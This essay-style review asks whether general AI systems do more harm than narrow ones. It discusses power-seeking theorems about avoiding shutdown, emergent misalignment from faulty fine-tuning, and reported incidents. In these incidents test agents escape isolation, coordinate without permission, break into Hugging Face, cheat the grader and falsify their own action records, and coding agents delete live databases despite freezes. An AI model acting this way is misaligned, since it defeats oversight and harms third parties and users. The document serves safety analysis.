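Suppose an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward can either let someone shut it down permanently or choose among three other permanent states. If the four states have different rewards, shutdown has the highest in six of the 24 possible ways to assign those rewards, so avoiding shutdown is better in the other 18. With 99 alternatives, shutdown is best in 1% of assignments. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Pac-Man, where most reward functions favor keeping the player alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's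 real scoring.

However, seeking power isn't necessarily optimal. Turner and colleagues construct a small world in which one move leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet when rewards are random, the move that leads to less power is twice as likely to be optimal.

The basic definition ignores differences in ability because it assumes a perfect agent. It would imply that everyone who buys a lottery ticket has the power to win, since some ticket they could choose would win. So Turner and colleagues offer a second definition based on the best policy the agent knows. In their example there are five final states, and reaching two of them requires finding one particular action among an astronomical number. If rewards are again random numbers from 0 to 1, the agent's power in this world depends only on what it knows. An agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2, one that knows how to reach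 three of the states has 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five has 5/6.

### What the theorems fail to show about trained systems

Turner and colleagues caution that they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. Their theorems cover optimal agents that can see the full state of a finite world, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their environment. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the requirement of optimality with retargetability, which roughly means that changing a decision-maker's settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), still predicts only that trained systems tend to seek power insofar as they optimize the reward used to train them.

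Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of this supports the fear that AI will disempower humanity. An agent may not pursue something that would be useful to it, and it can pursue some power without wanting enough to ruin everyone else. Most people could use more money, but they don't rob banks, because they also care about other people and the law. Thorstad also cites Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

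In one objection to the theorem, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave, where it does nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favor going there, so engineers could easily make dangerous agents harmless. But if a sensible agent would regard Dreamland as much the same as being switched off, counting states is a poor way to predict what agents will do.

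The more basic difficulty is that the theorem counts every shuffled goal equally, but training doesn't choose goals by shuffling. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Somebody could have those values the other way round, but an ordinary upbringing makes that very unlikely. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more wicked shuffles without making a wicked upbringing any more likely. The model doesn't include any training or learning of values, so it can't be used to predict which goals training tends to produce. Turner and colleagues partly accept this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

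Thorstad is right about the gap in the theorems, but some of the reasons for optimism are weak. One is that GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumors for research when asked to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is poor evidence of what an agent will do during a difficult task. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face could presumably have explained why breaking in was wrong.

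### Generality as a steep curve

Neither empowerment nor POWER measures how broad an agent's abilities are. In *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020) propose separate measures of capability, generality and control, which people often treat as one property. Their work is part of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's project *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*, whose web page includes the question of whether greater generality brings greater risk.

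One way to measure capability is to plot how often a system succeeds at tasks of each level of difficulty and take the area under the curve. The curve usually falls as tasks get harder. Adding a thousand impossible tasks to the test would lower the system's average score but wouldn't change the area.

Generality is the steepness of the curve that plots success rate against task difficulty. On a difficulty scale from 0 to 1, an all-rounder might solve every task up to 0.5 and nothing harder, while a specialist might solve half the tasks at every level. The area under both curves is 0.5, so the two are equally capable. But the all-rounder's curve drops steeply at 0.5 because the all-rounder has no gaps below that level, while the specialist's curve is flat because the specialist fails at many easy tasks and succeeds at many hard ones.

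Control in this paper mainly means low variability, which is different from the authority a system is granted. A system has high control if it passes through much the same states each time it does a task. Burden and Hernández-Orallo calculate control as the highest possible entropy minus the entropy of the states the system visits, where entropy measures how unpredictable those states are. They average this only over tasks at which the system nearly always succeeds.

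A grid of squares illustrates the measures. An agent moves one square at a time and has a fixed number of steps to reach a goal. Some squares are pits, and an agent that enters one stays there until time runs out. The difficulty of a layout is 1 minus the probability that an agent moving at random would reach the goal. Risk is the probability of falling into a pit.

An agent that moves at random has low capability, medium generality and very low control. One that always takes the best route scores high on all three. An agent that succeeds only when the goal is nearby is general but not very capable. An agent that trained mostly on layouts with the goal in the upper half of the grid, and succeeds only on those, is a specialist.

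Burden and Hernández-Orallo expect more generality to add some risk, partly because a system that does more tasks takes longer to check. But they also argue that generality and control can make a system more predictable. Someone who knows that a household assistant can do every easy task knows when to rely on it. An assistant that can't do some easy tasks, or is erratic enough to sometimes fail at simple ones, can be a hazard.

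Aguirre argued that generality makes systems less predictable. The two claims are compatible because the curve helps predict whether a system will succeed, while Aguirre was concerned with what it might do. Burden and Hernández-Orallo accept that people can't fully predict how a system will go about something it does better than they do. They also say that control makes a system safer only if its goals are acceptable, since a system can be reliably harmful.

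Their measure of generality also differs slightly from breadth of capability, because it doesn't count different kinds of task. A chatbot that writes poems, software and legal letters has great breadth, but it would have low generality if it often failed at odd simple questions.

Burden and Hernández-Orallo claim that in the grid world, more control means less risk, because an agent that varies its route less is less likely to stray into a pit. But they measure control only in layouts where the agent nearly always reaches the goal, which it can't do if it falls into a pit. The measure therefore leaves out the layouts where the serious danger lies. An agent could walk into the same pit every time in those layouts and still have high control.

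The paper proposes measures and reports no experimental results, so it doesn't test the claim. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, later applied revised measures to humans, other animals and AI systems. They measured how compact a curve was instead of its slope, because real curves were often too jagged for the slope to mean much. On 25 puzzles about series of letters, one person was more general but less capable than a particular program. On another test, simple learning programs were more general than humans of similar capability. Generality and capability therefore don't always increase together, though these tests didn't measure harm.

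Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2021), in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, measured a kind of harm in SafeLife, a set of grid worlds in which patterns of cells live or die according to fixed rules. An agent earned reward for building patterns in marked places, but damaging existing patterns did not affect its reward. The researchers trained two kinds of learning agent for 5, 10 or 30 million steps, added an agent that acted at random, and tested each on 13,000 rounds.

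Damage sometimes rose or fell steadily with the agents' other scores and sometimes changed direction, so harm evidently doesn't have to rise steadily with ability. The pattern depended a lot on how capable the agent was relative to the size and complexity of its world. One plausible explanation is that a very weak agent hardly gets anywhere, a mediocre one blunders around, and a good one goes straight to its target. The agents all had the same kind of task, so the experiment varied their skill much more than their breadth.

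### What could flatten the curve

An actor needs more than skills to carry out a plan. In *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues list other features that affect how much a system can do, including whether it can act physically, for example with a robotic hand, and what energy, data and computing power it depends on. Suppose 90% of the plans in the counting model also need a material that the actor can't get. Even with all 20 skills, the actor could then carry out only 10% of the plans. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power also implies that skills alone don't determine how much an actor can do.

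Time is another limit, since a single actor carrying out one plan a week would need about 298 years to finish all 15,504 plans. An actor with time for only one plan benefits from breadth mainly because its best option gets better, and in Turner and colleagues' measure that benefit soon levels off. An AI system that can run as thousands of copies is much less limited by time, though the copies would still compete for the same materials.

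Other people will also try to stop harmful plans. If they block each step one time in five, a five-step plan succeeds 33% of the time and a ten-step plan 11%. They can also focus on one skill that many plans need. In the counting model, making one skill useless stops a quarter of the plans, and making two skills useless stops 45%.

*Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* reports that an agent loses empowerment when it interacts with another agent whose behavior it can't predict accurately, so simulated agents that maximize their empowerment avoid colliding with others. A broadly capable actor might predict its opponents better, or switch to a plan they haven't blocked. Opposition should therefore flatten the curve less for actors that adapt well, but there is little theory for estimating how much less. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out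 that the standard single-agent measure of empowerment doesn't extend directly to several interacting agents.

To measure how breadth of effect grows with breadth of capability, researchers would have to vary breadth of capability while keeping skill, autonomy and granted authority the same. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) already provides part of what they need. It describes a method that plots a language model's success against difficulty for each of 18 abilities, and a related method that predicts success on new kinds of task.

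Researchers could put one capable model in a sealed test network, disable different combinations of its abilities, and count how many kinds of damage it could still do. If restoring the last ability added far more than restoring one halfway through, the steep curve would be roughly right. If it added less, the model probably had many routes to the same damage. They would also have to run the test with and without people or other AI systems the model could ask for help. They would record whether each failed plan failed because the model lacked a skill, a material or enough time, or because somebody stopped it. If plans rarely failed for lack of a skill, making the model broader would add little damage unless it also gained more resources or access.

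## What happens when a general AI system goes wrong

Until someone runs a test like that, the evidence has to come from other experiments and from accidents. Researchers have deliberately given language models faulty training in one subject and looked for damage in other subjects. In accidents from 2025 and 2026, AI agents did serious things that nobody had asked them to do.

### Faults that spread to other subjects

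In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't warn the user about it. When they then asked the model about topics unrelated to code, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans or suggested something dangerous. On one set of eight questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned in this way, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment, and Nature later published an extended version of the study. The rate of misaligned answers ranged from about 5% for an open model from Alibaba to about 50% for GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model.

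Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect. Neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in each example had requested it for a computer security class, so the flaws alone can't explain the result. The model seems to have learned something more general from answers that quietly harmed the person asking.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found it with training data on many other subjects. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and then write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to them. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set and tested it on 44 questions, on topics from hangovers to ruling the world. An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent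 toward humans or promoted something illegal or unethical.

Training on each set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, but training on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

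The researchers also produced the effect without showing the model bad examples. They trained o3-mini, a model that reasons step by step before answering, by giving it higher scores for wrong answers. It became more misaligned as training went on, and in its reasoning it sometimes took on what it called a "bad boy" persona.

This is strong evidence that a narrow fault can spread, but the training data was artificial, and in the main experiments every example was bad. When Wang and colleagues used data written by humans, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, although they did become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. The spread also varies by question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*,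 Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers from the model's internal activity before the faulty training.

### Causes and repair

Wang and colleagues looked for a cause inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features, many of which correspond to recognizable ideas. One feature, which they interpret as a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. The original training may therefore have already taught the model what malicious characters are like, and the bad examples pushed it toward behaving like one.

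Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found something similar in a smaller model. Blocking a persona-related part of the model's internal activity during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random part of the same size changed nothing. But the blocking also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior it was being trained on, so this method can't yet separate that behavior from the broader misalignment. In the same model, a fixed amount of bad data spread across four subjects did more broad damage than mixing subjects alone could explain.

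*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a competing account. It compares training on insecure and secure code in four model families, and proposes that faulty training also weakens a model's ability to keep different characters distinct. Both accounts could be partly right.

Surprisingly, about 200 good examples were enough to fully suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Wang and colleagues report that these examples can even be unrelated to alignment. The repair therefore spread across subjects, as the fault had. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), summarizing later work, reports that researchers have also restored good behavior by reactivating features associated with a helpful assistant.

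A fault can also pass from one model to another. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence containing a number with a negative association, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. This could make the second model misaligned, even though a developer reading the data would have seen only numbers.

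### The same mistake in a single-purpose classifier

Suppose a hospital trains a program to sort photographs of moles into "harmless" and "suspicious", but thousands of melanomas in the training data are labeled harmless. The program will miss melanomas, but it won't give criminal advice, however its internal features change, because it has only two possible outputs. The view that breadth decides the scale of harm is right on this point, since the same kind of mistake in a general model affects far more subjects.

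But the mole program could kill people, while the chatbots in these experiments only wrote unpleasant text for researchers. The narrow fault might also last longer. A car-repair assistant that suggests counterfeiting would alarm the first customer who saw it. A mole program that calls melanomas harmless seems normal until patients come back with advanced cancer, and even then the hospital may blame a doctor. How much harm a fault does is therefore a separate question from how widely it spreads, and depends mostly on what people do with the output.

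A spreading fault would be worrying in a system that acts on its own. A coding agent with access to a company's servers could act on a malicious tendency it picked up in training, and subtle sabotage would be harder to notice than a suggestion to rob a bank. These experiments mostly measured what models wrote in reply to questions, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent would act this way.

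### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got out of their isolated computers, coordinated with one another without permission, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in their task. The test, ExploitGym, required each agent to attack a particular piece of practice software and retrieve a short text as proof of success.

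METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that found a way to communicate, though OpenAI had meant each to work alone. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack, at most a few percent of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. But of the 533 agents that had been using the shared message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined.

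The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many of them had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Most of the agents had already obtained the proof text by cheating, but they believed a grader would also check how they got it. They hoped that records of other tests at Hugging Face would help them fool the grader.

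The agents were wrong about the grader. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had obtained the text, so the break-in could not have improved anyone's score. METR found that the agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Those that joined in did so because they thought the group's research on cheating would be widely useful and were generally inclined to help other agents. A few refused, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

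The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. The agents reached data that included five customer datasets, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026). They also got into four accounts on other services, according to Forlini's Fortune article *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). Most of the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered had failed, and the agents only simulated the destructive commands they sent to its cloud services. Some agents later gained control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers, though OpenAI says this did not affect customer data or its products.

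This incident is the clearest case so far of a general AI system doing harm outside its assigned task. Narrow programs can also do this, as when computer viruses spread further than their makers planned, but a virus doesn't select an unfamiliar company as a target by reasoning that it might hold useful clues. Still, hacking a real company is similar to hacking practice software, which the agents had already been doing, and all the harm was to computer systems and data. The incident supports the claim that such systems can extend their own control, but it is much weaker support for the claim that their failures will reach every area of life.

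It also bears on Grace's argument that humans owe their power more to cooperation than to individual intelligence. METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. But agents also interfered with each other's work, and they never found a general way to fool the grader during the period METR studied.

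METR's account has its own weaknesses. OpenAI invited the investigators, defined the period they would cover and could remove non-public information, though METR says the report discloses any important removals. The investigators spent six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, though they say these agents are often unreliable. They also admit that, in some drafting decisions, they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders.

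### Deleted data

Most accidents with AI agents are more mundane. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database, even though he had declared a freeze on all changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not restore the data, but the rollback worked.

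On April 24, 2026, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that one command also destroyed the backups, because PocketOS's cloud provider allowed it to, and that the outage lasted 30 hours. In October 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*).

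*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogs 72 incidents involving AI agents in real use. The main harm was data loss in 32 of them, leaked data in ten, and escape from containment in another ten. The most common causes were agents acting on the wrong target (23 incidents) and agents having authority that nobody checked (21). Agents that went beyond their assigned goal caused only ten. In one case, an email assistant shortened its record of a long conversation, lost the user's instruction to suggest deletions without carrying them out, and deleted more than 200 messages.

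A ten-line cleanup script with the wrong folder name could have deleted the same databases. These accidents therefore fit better with the view that harm depends on the authority a system is given than with the view that it depends on how broad the system's abilities are. Breadth may still have mattered indirectly, since people don't give a tool as limited as a spelling checker the password to a live database.

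*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) distinguishes harm caused by models failing at something people want from harm caused by models succeeding at something people don't want. The deletions are mostly the first kind, and more capable agents may make fewer of them. The break-in at Hugging Face took a great deal of skill, and more capable agents would be better at it.

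### The harm so far

So far, narrow systems have done much more damage than AI agents. None of the agent incidents described here killed anyone, whereas the 737 MAX crashes killed hundreds of people and CrowdStrike's faulty file cost companies billions of dollars. Nobody has published a total cost for the Hugging Face incident, but METR alone used about $400,000 worth of computing to investigate it. That puts the incident at level 2 or higher on the severity scale from Saeri and colleagues, and OpenAI's delayed research could easily push it to level 3. Chatbots may have done more harm than agents, since GPT-4o may have contributed to several suicides.

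There isn't enough evidence to conclude that general systems are safer than narrow ones. Accidents with narrow software have accumulated over decades, often in systems that control planes or radiation beams. AI agents have been in wide use for perhaps two years, and mostly handle code, email and documents. Nobody publishes how many agents are running or for how long, so it isn't possible to calculate a rate of harm per agent like the one for MCAS, the 737 MAX's faulty flight control function.

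### What incident databases leave out

Several organizations collect reports of harm from AI. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI (2026). Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that a separate monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, counted 435 in a single month at the start of 2026. That is more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025, so the totals evidently depend heavily on how each one searches and what it counts.

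*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) compared two incident databases. One had 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the other had 16, but only six appeared in both, so together they listed 30. If the databases were independent random samples, the usual estimate of the total would be 20 × 16 ÷ 6, or about 53. The real number is probably higher, because both databases draw on public reports and so tend to miss the same incidents.

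An incident has to pass several filters to get into a database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six: someone has to detect the harm, recognize AI as the cause, record it, and pass the record on, and then the report has to be picked up by the database and judged to be within scope. If 80% of incidents passed each filter, only 26% would pass all six. Sudden, dramatic and novel harms to vocal English speakers are likely to get through, but slow, widespread harms to people in remote places mostly don't.

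News coverage distorts the trend as well as the totals. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that databases built on media reports overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), public interest in AI raises the number of reports, but journalists lose interest in each kind of failure as it becomes routine. The paper suggests that underreporting is probably by far the larger effect. Databases may also mix accidents with demonstrations. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) separates them, listing the Replit deletion as realized harm and a 2025 attack on Microsoft's Copilot as a demonstrated capability, because nobody documented harm to a customer in the Copilot case.

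All this makes the databases nearly useless for comparing general systems with narrow ones. They cover AI, so Horizon and the Therac-25 mostly fall outside their scope. An agent that deletes a startup's database in nine seconds makes news around the world, but an infusion pump's overdose may be blamed on the nurse. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers hold much fuller records of their own systems, and the EU's AI Act now requires some developers to report serious incidents to regulators.

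### Expert judgments about worse harm

The harm that worries most researchers hasn't happened yet, so estimates of it are judgments. The largest recent collection comes from the Delphi study behind the severity scale. Saeri and colleagues ran the study between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. From a list of 24 risks, each expert rated only those they knew about, dividing 100 percentage points among the five levels of severity for each one. The ratings covered the next five years under two scenarios, one in which governments and companies add no new precautions and one in which they take practical, cost-effective ones. The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity.

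| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | Chance with practical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Centralization of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Without new precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the highest of the five levels. Even with precautions, they gave every risk at least a 5% chance.

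These numbers are hard to take at face value. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of calculation because the risks overlap and probably rise and fall together. For instance, an AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon could count under two headings in the table. The participants were also specialists in AI risk rather than proven forecasters, and people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues. Estimates from forecasting tournaments range from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though these are for much larger disasters.

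The study doesn't separate narrow systems from general ones, so it can't show which kind is worse. Its results suggest that experts think precautions matter a lot, since practical ones nearly halved the estimate for dangerous capabilities. Competition, which concerns how people behave rather than what AI can do, tied with dangerous capabilities for average severity.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio and colleagues published in February, gives no comparable probabilities. It divides the risks of general AI into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole, and says that some harms are already well documented while others remain uncertain but could be severe. It judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities to escape everyone's control, though they were improving in relevant ways. The Hugging Face incident five months later suggests that the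 improvement was quick, but it doesn't refute the report's judgment, since people regained control.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is worse for general systems because testing them before release has become less reliable. Models more often recognize when they are being tested, and they exploit loopholes in the tests, so testers could miss a dangerous ability.

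### Noticing, stopping and undoing the harm

OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing. In late May, one of its teams saw some forbidden internet access and an agent leaving messages for other agents. On July 4, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team opened an investigation the next day, but the people leading it didn't know about the messages. Hugging Face detected the break-in itself, with the help of AI, and announced it on July 16. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only after an alert on July 19.

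About eight weeks passed between the first sign and the discovery, compared with the two decades it took to establish the truth about Horizon. The agents also worked much faster than people do. They got their first working credentials for Hugging Face on July 10 and had broken into several of its clusters by July 12.

OpenAI says it had monitors that read the agents' reasoning but wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's belief that known methods would have prevented the incident, but the estimate is somewhat generous because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases it saw were small experiments aimed at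 the grader, not at humans, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed more skillful ones.

The repair in early July is the most important difference from the narrow systems. Once engineers understood the Patriot's clock error or the Therac-25's typing bug, their fixes kept working. OpenAI's security team closed one route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, which also happened to erase the agents' messages. By July 8, agents had found new ways to communicate and to reach the internet. This shows that blocking one route may not be enough when a system is searching for others. It isn't quite a case of AI defeating an attempt to stop it, because the team hadn't understood the messages and wasn't trying to prevent them.

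The agents were easier to stop once people knew about them. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13, though many of their runs had ended by then. OpenAI began shutting down the remaining tests on July 19, then locked away the model mainly responsible and paused some of its training. At PocketOS, the harm was complete in nine seconds, so nobody had time to stop the agent, and only a limit on what it could delete would have helped.

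| Incident | What people could undo | What they could not |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, 2025 | The deletion, with a rollback | Lost working time |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Some or all of the deletion, with the provider's help | A 30-hour outage |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Stolen credentials and compromised machines, by replacing them | The exposure of private data |

ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that PocketOS's provider helped restore data within an hour of its chief executive getting involved, but that full reconstruction would take weeks. At Hugging Face, some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. Deleting the public copy doesn't remove any copies that people had already downloaded.

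In all these cases, the people in charge could still switch the system off, and the failures damaged data but injured no one. Nobody has comparable evidence about agents that run a power grid or a hospital's equipment, or about agents that expect to be shut down and try to prevent it. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Chin adds that writing on catastrophic AI risk rarely sets out the steps by which today's capabilities would lead to a disaster. Without those steps, it is hard to know what to test.
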